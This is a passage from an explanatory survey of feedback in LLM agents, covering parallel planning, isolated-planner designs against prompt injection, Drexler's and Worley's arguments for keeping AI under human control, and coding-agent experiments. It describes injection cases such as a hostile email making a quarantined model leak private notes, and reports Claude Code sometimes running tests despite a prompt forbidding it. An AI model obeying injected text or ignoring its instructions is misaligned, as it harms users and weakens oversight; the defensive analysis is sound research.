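*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) gives two measures for such a graph. Depth is the number of tasks in the longest chain, and breadth is the total number of tasks divided by the depth. If every task takes equally long, the breadth is the maximum speedup from running tasks in parallel. The Microsoft question has three tasks and a depth of 2, so its maximum speedup is 1.5 times. A question that compares Google's workforce with that of Instagram's parent company needs an extra lookup to identify the parent, so it has four tasks, a depth of 3 and a maximum speedup of 1.33 times. Early errors have more chances to spread in deep graphs, and models can struggle to write broad ones because they write a plan as a single line of text. Wei cites a test in which GPT-4 was 15% worse at planning graphs than at planning sequences.

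Kim and colleagues compared LLMCompiler with ReAct and with an OpenAI feature that lets a model request several calls at once. They used GPT-3.5 for the first two sets below and GPT-4 Turbo for the third. Each entry gives accuracy and average time per question.

| Benchmark | ReAct | OpenAI's parallel calls | LLMCompiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA comparisons | 62.5%, 7.1 s | 62.1%, 4.4 s | 62.0%, 4.0 s |
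| Movie recommendations | 72.5%, 20.5 s | 77.0%, 7.4 s | 77.1%, 5.5 s |
| ParallelQA | 89.1%, 35.9 s | 87.3%, 19.3 s | 89.4%, 16.7 s |

LLMCompiler's largest gain in accuracy over ReAct was about 9 points, on ParallelQA with the open model LLaMA-2 70B. On about 20% of those questions, ReAct repeated earlier calls.

A model that uses OpenAI's feature (the middle column) reads the results of each round of calls before it requests the next, so it still has feedback, yet it saved at least 85% as much time as LLMCompiler. Most of the speedup therefore comes from running calls in parallel, which doesn't require hiding results from the planner. The token savings depend more on planning everything at once. On ParallelQA, LLMCompiler's model read 9,200 tokens per question, compared with 25,000 for OpenAI's feature and 46,000 for ReAct.

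The questions also suited advance planning. Kim and colleagues used only the HotpotQA questions that compare two things, and they wrote ParallelQA so that the first paragraph of a Wikipedia article would always contain the necessary fact. An agent with feedback therefore had few unexpected results to respond to. For the Game of 24, where a player must combine four numbers to make 24, they found that no single fixed graph would work, because each round starts from the best partial solutions of the last. They therefore sent the results back to the planner after each round. With GPT-4, this solved 75.3% of the games in about a third of the time taken by a search method without the graph, which solved 74%.

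In the simulated store WebShop, LLMCompiler bought the right item 55.6% of the time with GPT-4, compared with 35.2% for ReAct. ReAct tended to choose an item before collecting enough information about the others. LLMCompiler did better because it collected more observations, opening all the search results, usually ten, and comparing them before buying.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Atomic Task Graph*, have since applied graphs to longer interactive tasks. Their system divides a task into smaller and smaller parts until each is a single tool call. It then has the model imagine the plan running, to catch missing steps, before the agent does anything. With Llama 3 8B, a small open model, the average scores were:

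| Environment | ReAct | Atomic Task Graph |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 3.3 | 63.7 |
| WebShop (shopping) | 19.3 | 68.4 |
| ScienceWorld (science experiments) | 23.7 | 56.8 |

When a step fails, the system finds the part of the graph responsible and rewrites it, so it is not open loop. In tests with another small model, Mistral-7B, removing these repairs lowered the score by 7.7 points in ALFWorld and 6.5 in ScienceWorld. Removing the imagined run lowered it by 4.9 and 4.0. The full system led ReAct by 49 points in ALFWorld with that model, so most of its lead did not depend on repairs. But the ReAct scores look too low for a fair comparison. GPT-4 reached only 41 with ReAct in this study's version of ALFWorld, while the older PaLM-540B reached 71 with its best prompt in Yao and colleagues' tests. Differences in the prompts may explain part of the gap.

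### The isolated planner

ReWOO and LLMCompiler hold back observations mainly to save time and money. The isolated planner does it for security. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues trace the design to a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison, which uses two models. The planner has access to tools but never reads untrusted text, and a second, quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. In a later version the planner writes a complete program. If a user asks an agent to send a report to a client whose address is somewhere in a forwarded message, the program might be:

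```
message = read_mail("latest forwarded message")
address = ask_reader("Find the client's address", message)
send_email(address, report)
```

The planner writes all three lines from the user's request alone. The software runs the first line and stores the message under the name `message`. For the second line, it passes the text to the quarantined model, which returns an address. The software stores this under the name `address` and inserts it into the third line only when it sends the email. The planner can refer to `address` but never receives its value.

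*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) compares the quarantined model to a pure function, which is code that only turns an input into an output. The protection fails if the program ever runs that output as code, which ordinary programming languages do not prevent. *SPA* (2026) describes a more restricted language with six kinds of step, only one of which can affect the outside world. For each tool or reading step, the planner must write down, from trusted information, the step's purpose and what its result will mean. Anyone who inspects the plan can then compare each step with its stated purpose.

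An attacker can still interfere through the values, as with the planted calendar entry. A false address in the forwarded message would send the report to the wrong person. Dongol describes a plan that reads a user's private notes and an email from an attacker, has the quarantined model write a reply using both, and sends the reply to the attacker. An instruction in the email could make the model copy the notes into its reply. A stricter version labels each value as trusted or untrusted, and a monitor checks the labels before allowing a call.

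Designers can also limit what the quarantined model may return. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an agent that must find the month's invoices among a user's files and email them to the accounts department. A separate copy of the model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can still be wrongly labelled an invoice, but it cannot affect how the agent treats any other file.

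### What plan-then-execute gives up

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the fixed list with blanks *plan-then-execute*. They compare it to control-flow integrity, which stops an attacker from changing the order in which a program's instructions run. They propose the pattern for three of the ten applications they study and openly acknowledge its drawbacks.

An assistant that organizes files on a computer can't easily commit to a list of commands in advance when the right command depends on the result of an earlier one. Committing may also protect very little. If a prompt injection controls the details of the commands, an agent restricted to searching for files and moving them could still find sensitive documents and move them to a public drive.

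Another application answers questions from a database. With a fixed plan, the agent can write a query, analyze the result and draw a chart, but it can't judge whether the result answers the question or try another query if it doesn't. This loss affects ordinary use, because databases often hold something slightly different from what the person asking had in mind.

The safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider for software engineering keeps outside code and documentation away from the main model. A quarantined model converts this material into a strict description of the available functions, with names limited to perhaps 30 characters. The agent loses the explanations and examples that programmers rely on. The researchers conclude that developers should build agents for particular applications and combine several protections.

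Their case for email is more persuasive, but one of their own examples weakens it. A user tells the assistant to reply to a message with the information the sender wants. The assistant can plan to read the message, search recent mail and write back, but the sender decides what the assistant searches for, and the message could contain a hidden request for something confidential. If the sender instead wants the user to fill in a form or choose a meeting time, the steps also depend on the message. A planner could write branches for the most likely requests, as Foerster and colleagues' planner did for desktop tasks, but not for a request nobody expected.

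Beurer-Kellner and colleagues would not count all of this as a loss, because they think an assistant should not take new instructions from untrusted material. That is reasonable when the user wants a summary of a message, but less so when the user says "do what Maria asks in her email", because then the instructions in the email are the task. An isolated planner never reads the email, so it can neither carry out Maria's instructions nor tell them from an attacker's. Letting it read her email would solve the problem only if nobody else could insert text into her messages.

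Whether this view is correct therefore depends on how often people make requests of this kind. The experiments with ReWOO and LLMCompiler do not show this, since they mostly used questions whose steps a planner could foresee.

### Dividing roles and keeping people involved

Some writers would separate planning from action for another reason, to keep very capable AI under control. Eric Drexler proposes "open agencies", in which some models suggest plans, others criticize them, and separate systems carry out limited tasks with budgets and deadlines. He objects to the common picture of advanced AI as a single agent that makes its own plans, possibly in secret, and carries them out. In an open agency, a plan has to be clear enough for another system to follow, and people can reject one that is badly explained. In his later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, people choose between plans,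 with AI systems advising them.

Drexler's proposal divides roles but keeps feedback, so it doesn't support planning everything in advance. Independent systems monitor and evaluate the work, and the planners use their findings to revise the plan. According to the later essay, these assessments should inform changes to the goals as well as the methods. For example, if builders find that the ground under a new factory is too soft, they report this to the planners, who propose different foundations. An open agency can therefore be a closed loop that runs through several systems and people, and an isolated planner's failures on some task are not evidence against it. Drexler's argument also gives no reason to hide a tool's result from a planner.

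He also accepts that a single agent may be better for narrow activities that require fast decisions, such as driving. His examples of work that suits an agency are slower, like developing a drug. Branwen's point about human approval applies here too, because each handover takes time.

Gordon Worley argues that limiting feedback can make AI safer. An open-loop system may be very good at reaching a goal, but it cannot use the results of its actions to improve. Someone else has to improve it, which gives a person the chance to decide whether the improvement is a good idea. Worley would therefore restrict AI that can change its own behavior without a training process that involves people. He acknowledges that two open-loop systems can form a closed loop together, that a language model with fixed parameters can still adapt to what appears in its context, and that people might improve an open-loop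 system until it became dangerous.

The argument is stronger for learning between tasks than for feedback within one. A company could record an open-loop agent's failures every day and automatically retrain it on them. The agent would see no results while it worked, yet it would keep improving without anyone's approval. Another agent might read every error message during a task but keep nothing afterwards, so it would be no more capable on the next task. Worley's concern applies more to the first agent, although only the second gets feedback while it works.

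Withholding feedback during a task can also make an agent more dangerous. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete duplicate photographs, and its plan wrongly assumes that one folder contains only copies. An agent that checks each result could notice that it is deleting originals and stop, while one that follows a fixed plan will empty the folder.

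## The view that the kind of feedback matters most

Other researchers think the content of an agent's observations matters more than how many it gets. In their view, a loop helps when an observation brings information the model lacks and can trust. Otherwise the loop adds tokens, delay and more chances to misread something. At the locked door, the sheet contains a fact the agent could not have worked out. A light that turns green for the right code would let the agent check the code without relying on its own judgement. A camera pointed at the agent's hand would add nothing, because the agent already knows which keys it pressed.

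### A test with every fact in the prompt

Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, tested what a loop adds when the agent has all the facts at the start. They used 102 problems from Blocksworld, a standard puzzle in planning research, in which a plan must rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. The prompt gave the rules, the starting position and the goal. Nothing in Blocksworld happens by chance, so a perfect reasoner could work out the result of every move in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, had 180 seconds for each problem and worked in one of two ways:

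- *Direct*: the model wrote a whole plan and a program checked it. If the plan failed, the model started again from the same prompt, without learning what had gone wrong.
- *Stepwise*: the model chose one action at a time. A simulator then returned the new positions of the blocks and reported whether the model had reached the goal. The model could also go back to the start or submit a whole plan for checking.

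| | Direct | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 65 (63.7%) | 68 (66.7%) |
| Ran out of time | 37 | 28 |
| Gave up | 0 | 6 |
| Tokens per problem attempted | 28,488 | 169,864 |
| Tokens per problem solved | 44,705 | 254,796 |

The stepwise agent's success rate was 3 percentage points higher than the direct agent's, but it used 5.7 times as many tokens per solution, and its plans were no shorter. In one band of ten hard problems it did worse, solving 20% while the direct agent solved 50%. It also declared six problems unsolvable, four of which the direct agent solved. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved 87 of the 102 problems.

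The researchers ran each problem only once, and the stepwise agent's three extra solutions are too few to show an advantage. The direct agent solved at least four problems that the stepwise agent missed, so the stepwise agent solved at least seven that the direct agent missed. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as seven to four more than half the time.

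The direct agent also had some feedback, because it could retry until the checker accepted a plan. It needed a median of two attempts on the problems it solved, so at most 32 of its 65 solutions came on the first attempt. With only one attempt, it would have solved at most 31% of the problems. Retrying at least doubled the success rate, while letting the agent see every move instead of retrying changed it by 3 percentage points.

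Göbel and colleagues suspect that the model was recalling Blocksworld solutions from its training. When it succeeded, its plans were often shorter than those of a program designed to shorten plans. Stronger models seem to do more than recall. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) had models write whole plans for 360 new problems without tools or feedback. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, compared with 234 for the best conventional planner, and still solved 231 when random strings replaced all the names. As models get better at working out the results of their actions, seeing those results helps them less.

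Agents that act step by step can do worse than models that write a whole plan first, even when the agents can request accurate information. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) compared the two approaches. The agents could ask for the current state at any time, but an action returned only an acknowledgement, and an illegal action ended the run. The best whole-plan system solved 78% of the solvable tasks, and no stepwise agent solved more than 40%.

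The stepwise version was no harder than planning everything in advance, because an agent with enough calls could write a complete plan first and then carry it out. Instead, the agents acted far more often than they checked the state, and most failed runs ended with an illegal action. Success varied more between models than between designs, so a better model might check more often.

### Self-judged progress and outside verdicts

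Göbel and colleagues attribute their small gain to the agent having to judge its own progress. A coding agent can learn from a failed test that its program is wrong, without relying on its own opinion of the code. In Blocksworld, the simulator confirmed that a move was legal but didn't show whether it brought the goal any closer. The model had to judge that itself, and it judged badly on the four solvable problems that it abandoned.

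Göbel and colleagues call this feedback "self-assessed", which is only partly accurate. The simulator reported when the model reached the goal and would check any complete plan, but the model had no external measure of its progress along the way. They suggest adding an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal but have not tested this. Their comparison with coding has another weakness. A test result often contains information that a programmer could not easily have predicted, while the positions of the blocks followed from the rules. Either difference could explain why coding agents gain more from feedback.

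*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) gives better evidence on the choice of judge, because it changes the judge and keeps the problems the same. GPT-4 attempted 100 problems in each of four sets: the Game of 24, graph coloring (coloring the points of a network so that no two linked points match), Blocksworld, and a disguised Blocksworld whose actions are renamed with unrelated words. Either GPT-4 or a reliable checking program then judged each answer, for up to 15 rounds. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

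| Method | Game of 24 | Graph coloring | Blocksworld | Disguised Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 judges its own answers | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Program replies only right or wrong | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Program names the first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| 15 fresh attempts, program picks a correct one | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| 25 fresh attempts, program picks a correct one | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |

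GPT-4's score fell on three of the four sets when it judged its own answers, mainly because it rejected correct ones, including 113 of 118 correct colorings. A reliable checking program accepts every correct answer, so using one cannot lower the score below that of the first attempt.

For the fresh attempts, the researchers asked the same question repeatedly, with no record of earlier answers or errors. On three sets this worked about as well as explaining the mistakes. Pass@k, the share of tasks solved by at least one of k attempts, overstates success when nobody can tell which attempt worked (see the first section). With a reliable checker, pass@k is the real success rate as long as failed attempts do no damage.

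In Stechly and colleagues' Blocksworld tests, telling the model its first error raised the score to 87%, compared with 60% for telling it only whether its plan was correct and 72% for 25 fresh attempts. These results suggest that the detail of the feedback matters, although Stechly and colleagues conclude that it hardly does. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) sets out their broader position that language models supply candidate answers and external verifiers must check them.

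Later work is more favourable to self-judgement. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports that models improved their answers by reviewing them alone or consulting outside sources, although the gains from outside sources were steadier. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training can make even small models much more accurate at judging their own solutions. A developer who relies on self-judgement still has to find out how well a particular model judges its own work.

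External feedback helps only if the model can act on it. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write short texts that met exact rules, such as a word count. After each draft, a program listed every rule the text still broke, and the model had up to eight revisions to fix them. Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B, a very small model, to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Size did not fully explain the differences, since Llama 3.1 8B met the length rules 85.4% of the time and the similarly sized GLM-4 9B 8.3% when both started from the same drafts. Failed runs often returned to a text that the program had already rejected.

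### Worked examples in ReAct's prompts

In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) questioned why ReAct had done so well in ALFWorld, a simulated household. ReAct alternates written thoughts with actions, and its prompts contained two worked examples of the same kind of task the agent had to do. Verma and colleagues changed only these examples. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed under some of their changes.

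| Change to the examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Thoughts replaced with filler | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Synonyms for objects and places | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50.0 |
| One example of a different kind of task | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60.0 |
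| Both examples of a different kind of task | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

The three GPT models did better when all the thoughts came before the first action, and filler such as a stock phrase of encouragement barely lowered their success. But every model did much worse when neither example matched the task. Even when the examples showed how to put one object somewhere and the task was to put two there, GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9%. Verma and colleagues conclude that ReAct's gains came from the similarity between the examples and the task, and that the model was copying a pattern instead of reasoning about what it saw.

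This explanation fits Claude 3 Opus less well, since filler cut its success almost in half. Claude and GPT-4 were also tested on only 60 tasks each.

The experiment shows that these models could make little use of the results of their actions without an example to imitate. It does not show that observations are useless, because every version of the agent still received the result of every action.

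Defenders of ReAct can reply that the examples taught an untrained model how to write commands and search a room, and that a model trained for such work doesn't need them. This is largely right for current models. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) runs a ReAct-style agent in ALFWorld with brief instructions and no worked examples, so similarity to an example cannot explain the agent's successes.

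The reply doesn't prove that the loop itself caused the agent's success, however. That agent's prompt also lists the available actions at every turn, and *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful* (2025) reports that such lists change success rates in ALFWorld and a similar environment by roughly 10–20%. Without a list, an agent that types an invalid command learns only that nothing happened. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 wrote commands that ALFWorld did not recognize and got stuck repeating invalid actions. These agents received feedback after every step, but it didn't include which commands were valid.

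### How often to replan

If many observations change nothing, an agent has little reason to rewrite its plan after each one. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, treat the decision as a comparison of costs and benefits. Let p be the agent's current plan, p′ the new plan it would write, and V the future reward it can expect under a plan. The agent should replan when

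E[V(p′) − V(p)] > C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise.

The first two drawbacks are the text the model must write and the time this takes. C_noise is the harm from changing plans too often, which grows as the agent replans more often and shrinks as its plans get better. The agent never calculates these quantities, but training can teach it to behave roughly as if it did.

Paglieri and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a survival game like Minecraft. They used a large model without extra training and a smaller one that first imitated recorded games and then learned by trial and error.

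| Model | When it plans | Reward | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, no extra training | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| | Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| | When it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

For the large model, planning at every step worked hardly better than never planning and used 69 times as many tokens. In a second test, agents searched a network they could only partly see, and the agent that planned at every step backtracked most often.

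Agents had to learn when to plan. Models told to plan only when necessary tended to plan either always or never. When the small model learned only by trial and error, without the recorded games, it scored 0.210 if it could choose when to plan and 0.274 if it never planned.

All these agents, including those that never wrote a plan, saw every observation. The results therefore concern how often an agent should rethink. An open-loop agent could do much worse than the agents that never planned.

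How often an agent should update its plan also depends on how it was trained. *PilotRL* (2025) describes an agent that updates its plan at every step. Updating every five steps instead lowered its success rate by 14.96% on a set of navigation tasks. The agent was trained with an update at every step, which may have made it worse at following an older plan.

*Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (Wang, Karnik and colleagues, 2025) tested three models that directed a robot arm in four tasks, such as putting the fruit on a plate and everything else in a basket. Nothing moved unless the arm moved it. Compared with never revising the plan, replanning after a failed action raised by an average of 21.7% the share of trials in which every object ended up properly placed. It did not make the robot better at following rules about which object went where.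 The researchers attribute this mostly to the agent having only one chance to replan. The kind of feedback may also explain it, since a collision produced an error report and a lemon in the wrong container did not.

Replanning after every two actions gave the highest completion rate in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, but the difference was statistically significant in only two. Replanning more often gave the agent more chances to fix its plan, but also to spoil it. The information the agent received when it replanned mattered more than how often it did so. Including the old plan and a record of which actions had worked raised completion in 21 of 24 comparisons, by 28.2% on average.

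An agent can also wait to replan until its partner does something unexpected, as *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) describes. In one setting, this agent replanned twice per episode and earned a reward of 1,533, while an agent on a fixed schedule replanned 43 times and earned 1,490. In another setting, the agent on the fixed schedule earned more, 515 to 337. Waiting lets the agent plan less often, but something still has to watch the partner to notice when its behavior changes.

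## Software tasks with feedback removed

Researchers have measured the feedback penalty most directly in software. A coding agent gets much of its feedback by running code, and an experimenter can forbid this without changing anything else, then score the result with hidden tests. The measured penalties range from 65 percentage points to below zero, where agents scored better without the feedback. Much of this variation depends on what the agent could still find out without running code.

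### Database queries and shell commands

*InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) made one of the early comparisons of language models working with and without feedback. It gave the models 1,034 questions to answer by querying a database and 200 jobs, such as counting or moving files, to do by typing commands into a Linux shell. In one version, the model submitted a single piece of code based only on the request. In the other, it saw the output or error message after each attempt and could try again, for up to ten turns. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved, for five of the seven models.

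| Model | Databases, one attempt | Databases, ten turns | Shell, one attempt | Shell, ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.1 | 73.7 | 34.0 | 48.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.5 | 47.3 | 34.5 | 46.5 |
| PaLM 2 (text-bison) | 11.5 | 12.9 | 17.0 | 22.5 |
| StarChat 16B | 8.9 | 9.7 | 17.7 | 23.7 |
| Vicuna 13B | 2.6 | 6.3 | 16.0 | 24.5 |

Without feedback, GPT-4 scored 64.6 points lower on database tasks and 14.5 points lower on shell tasks. The first figure greatly overstates the benefit of feedback, because the model making a single attempt did not know the names of the database's tables or columns. When given feedback and asked how many countries each continent has, a GPT-3.5 model queried a table named "continent", got an error, listed the tables and found one named "continents", but still ran out of turns before answering correctly. In 60% of second turns, GPT-3.5's queries listed the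 database's tables or described one of them. The shell requests usually named the files involved and hinted at the right command, so there was less to discover.

A developer who has the names used in the database can put them in the prompt. When Yang and colleagues did so, GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 67.9% of the questions in one attempt and 72.8% with retries, so the penalty for having only one attempt fell from 36.8 points to 4.9. The one-attempt score was also far higher than the 47.3% the model had scored with feedback but without the database's structure. The penalties for two Google models were 2.5 and 5.7 points. The researchers did not run this test on GPT-4, so it is unknown how much of its 64.6-point penalty would have remained.

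The retries had another advantage because they ended only when the answer was right or the turns ran out. The model never had to judge whether it had finished, and it could not spoil a correct answer by continuing. Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo with two styles of prompt that let it decide when to stop. On databases it did better than before, scoring 58.7% with ReAct, so the stopping rule cannot explain the whole gain there. On shell tasks it scored 20.5% with ReAct and 28.0% with a prompt that asked for a plan first, both below the 34.5% it scored in one attempt without feedback. The scoring method may partly explain these lower results, since the last output had to match the expected one exactly, and an agent that ran one more command to check its work could lose credit for a correct answer.

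Weaker models gained little from feedback on the database questions. Ten turns raised StarChat's score by 0.8 points and the PaLM 2 model's by 1.4, although their error messages were as informative as GPT-4's. Even the better models levelled off in later turns, when they tended to repeat earlier commands or make small changes to a query that needed rethinking. A small drop in score when feedback is removed can therefore mean either that the feedback contained little the model needed or that the model could not use it.

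### Repairing software without running it

Most later comparisons use SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in public software projects. The agent gets a project's code from before the bug was fixed and a user's report of the problem, and writes a repair. Hidden tests check whether the repair works. SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified are subsets of the collection, and people checked the tasks in Verified.

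Agentless, a system that Xia and colleagues published in 2024, was an early challenge to the usual loop. It finds the faulty code, writes possible repairs, and then validates them, always in that order. Its results were competitive with those of agents that explored a project and ran tests as they went. But Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Run or Not to Run* that Agentless dropped both the loop and repeated test runs, so its results cannot show how much each contributed. Agentless also got some evidence from validation after it wrote the repairs, in time to affect which one it submitted.

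Lin and colleagues kept the loop and varied only the agent's permission to run code. They tested three agents on the first 100 problems from SWE-bench Lite and the first 100 from SWE-bench Verified. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2, and the open-source OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much weaker model. Each agent tried each problem once at each of five permission levels, for 3,000 attempts in all.

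At the lowest level, the prompt told the agent not to run the project's tests or scripts, and the researchers did not install the software the project depends on. The next two levels allowed one and three test runs, which the agent had to keep track of itself. At the fourth level, the agent could run anything but had to consider whether each run was worthwhile, and at the fifth it had no limits. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

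| Agent and problems | No runs | One run | Three runs | Cost-aware | No limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64 | 64 | 65 | 67 | 67 |
| Codex, Lite | 74 | 68 | 69 | 71 | 73 |
| Codex, Verified | 73 | 72 | 73 | 71 | 75 |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7 | 14 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13 | 17 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

Without any test runs, the two commercial agents scored an average of 1.25 points lower, and OpenCode's average score did not change. Claude Code also used 56% fewer tokens on Lite and 62% fewer on Verified, and took about half as long. Codex used only 14% fewer tokens on Lite and 1% fewer on Verified.

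The experiment was too small to establish that the penalty is this low. Across 400 comparisons, the commercial agents solved 21 problems only with unlimited runs and 16 only without any. If the comparisons are treated as independent, those counts give a rough 95% interval for the penalty of about −2 to 4 points. The uncertainty is larger for a single agent on 100 problems. Claude Code's score of 63% on Lite, for example, has an interval from 53% to 72%. Lin and colleagues also formally tested whether each pair of scores was equivalent to within 5 points, and only one of the six comparisons, Codex on Verified, passed.

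Claude Code did not fully obey the ban either. It tried to run tests about 0.8 times per problem and got a usable result about 0.4 times, compared with about five times without limits. The researchers therefore repeated the Verified problems with software blocking the test commands. Claude Code then solved 63%, against 67% without limits. On the 84 Verified problems where it had never tried to break the original ban, its solve rate was 4.8 points lower under the ban than without limits. Neither difference is statistically significant, but both are larger than the headline average, and a 4-point difference would matter to a developer choosing between two agents.

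Lin and colleagues did not find that running code mattered more for complicated bugs, though they had expected it might. On the Verified problems, Claude Code's penalty for not running code was 6.5 points where the official repair changed one place in the code and 8 points where it changed two or three. Where the repair changed four or more places, Claude Code did better without running anything, solving six problems instead of three. That last result is the least reliable because the group had only 13 problems, but without them the overall penalty would have been about 7 points instead of 3.

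#### Why test runs added so little

The commercial agents rarely needed to run code to find the bug. On problems they solved both with and without running code, they edited a correct file more than 95% of the time in either case. Claude Code often ran code before its first edit, but only 80 of 164 such runs on these problems helped locate the bug. The rest mostly returned uninformative messages or errors about missing software. In 54 to 66% of all attempts, the commercial agents made one edit and didn't revise it.

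Tests run after an edit had a different weakness, which was that they could pass even when the agent's repair was wrong. Among the problems that remained unsolved either way, Claude Code's own tests had passed at least once in 81% of cases and Codex's in all of them. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) describes the temporary tests agents write as a way to inspect what a program does, partly by printing values. That can help an agent understand the code, but a printed value does not show whether the repair does what the user asked.

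OpenCode had trouble with the volume of feedback because its model could hold about 65,000 tokens and test output filled much of that space. It produced a repair for 74 of the 100 Lite problems when allowed one run but for only 50 with unlimited runs, which is why it did best with one run. However, it solved so few problems with any number of permitted runs that its average penalty of zero is weak evidence about other agents.

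#### What the agents could still see

Training data may also have lowered the penalty. SWE-bench consists of public bugs with public repairs, and a model that has read a project's repaired code has less to learn from running the broken version. Lin and colleagues checked for copying by comparing the repairs each agent wrote with and without test runs. The repairs were identical in 24% of cases for Claude Code and 1% for Codex, which is evidence against simple recitation. But a model that can't recite a repair can still know a popular library well enough to predict what its code will do.

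The researchers cite OpenCode as further evidence because its model finished training before SWE-bench Verified appeared. This offers limited reassurance, since Verified is a subset of the original 2023 SWE-bench, whose bugs and repairs were already public.

The agents that could not run tests were still in a closed loop. They could list directories, search the project, read any file and then choose what to read next, and they could use Python for small calculations. Their repair depended on what they found. An open-loop agent would have had to write the repair from the bug report alone, or commit in advance to which files it would read and change. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that banning test runs does not cut an agent off from its environment. The experiment does not fully support their suggestion that agents benefit more from deeper reasoning than from more frequent interaction, because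 it changed neither the amount of reasoning nor the agents' freedom to explore.

They also limit their conclusions to repairing bugs of this kind. Making a program faster usually requires measuring it, and some security flaws show up only when the program runs.

### Changing the tools but keeping the feedback

*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) provides a useful control for the effect of an agent's software. Yang and colleagues gave Claude Code and Codex three sets of tools: the usual full set, a shell with some tools for reading files, and a single tool for running Python and shell code. All three let the agent run code and see the results. They tested the agents on 100 SWE-bench problems and 93 computing tasks, and ran everything three times. Their models were newer than those Lin and colleagues had.

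Success rates differed by less than 3 points between tool sets. Cost varied much more, with the single tool 25% cheaper than its cheapest rival in one case and 14% more expensive in another. So Lin and colleagues' average penalty of 1.25 points is no larger than the difference an ordinary change of tools can make. The 4-point penalty under the stricter ban is slightly larger.

Chance alone can lower the retained share, which is the percentage of problems solved with unlimited test runs that an agent also solves without any. By Lin and colleagues' counts, this share was 89% for Claude Code, 96% for Codex and 60% for OpenCode. When Yang, Yu and Desell ran each SWE-bench problem nine times, three with each tool set, the outcome was the same every time for only 74% of problems with Claude Code and 79% with Codex. Lin and colleagues ran the agents with unlimited test runs only once, so they could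 not compare the retained shares with how often an agent solves the same problem again under unchanged conditions.

The form of feedback seems to have mattered more for earlier models. Yang, Yu and Desell cite a 2024 experiment in which the agent SWE-agent scored 10.7 points higher with specially designed tools than with a plain shell. More recently, mini-SWE-agent, which has only a shell, has scored above 74% on SWE-bench Verified.

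### Better tests

If an agent's own tests often pass wrong repairs, removing them does little harm because the tests are poor. *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing where the tests came from. This resembles the previous section's distinction between self-judged and external feedback, except that here a model may also write the external tests.

A bug may appear only when a list is empty. An agent that overlooks this case may fix the code for ordinary lists and then write a test that uses an ordinary list. The test passes because the fix and the test contain the same mistake. Writing more tests may not help, because the agent still has no reason to think of the empty list.

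Their system, ExecCritic, divides the work as follows:

1. A *test agent* reads the bug report and the faulty code and writes a test, without seeing any attempted repair.
2. A program runs the test on the faulty code. The test must fail there, since it is supposed to detect the bug. The program then locks it so that nobody can change it.
3. A *repair agent* writes a repair from the bug report and the code.
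4. The program runs the locked test on the repair. If it fails, the repair agent sees the output, though not the test itself, and may revise its work up to five times. If the test passes, the program submits the repair.

In one case from the web framework Django, the agent's first repair checked a setting's type only if the setting was not empty, so it did not check an empty list. The locked test failed, the agent changed the condition, and the second version passed.

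Tao and colleagues compared this with a repair agent that received no test and one that received the official hidden tests normally used to check whether a bug is fixed. The table gives the average percentage of problems GPT-5.6 solved over three runs. SWE-bench Pro is the harder of the two sets.

| Problems | No supplied test | Generated test | Official tests |
|---|---|---|---|
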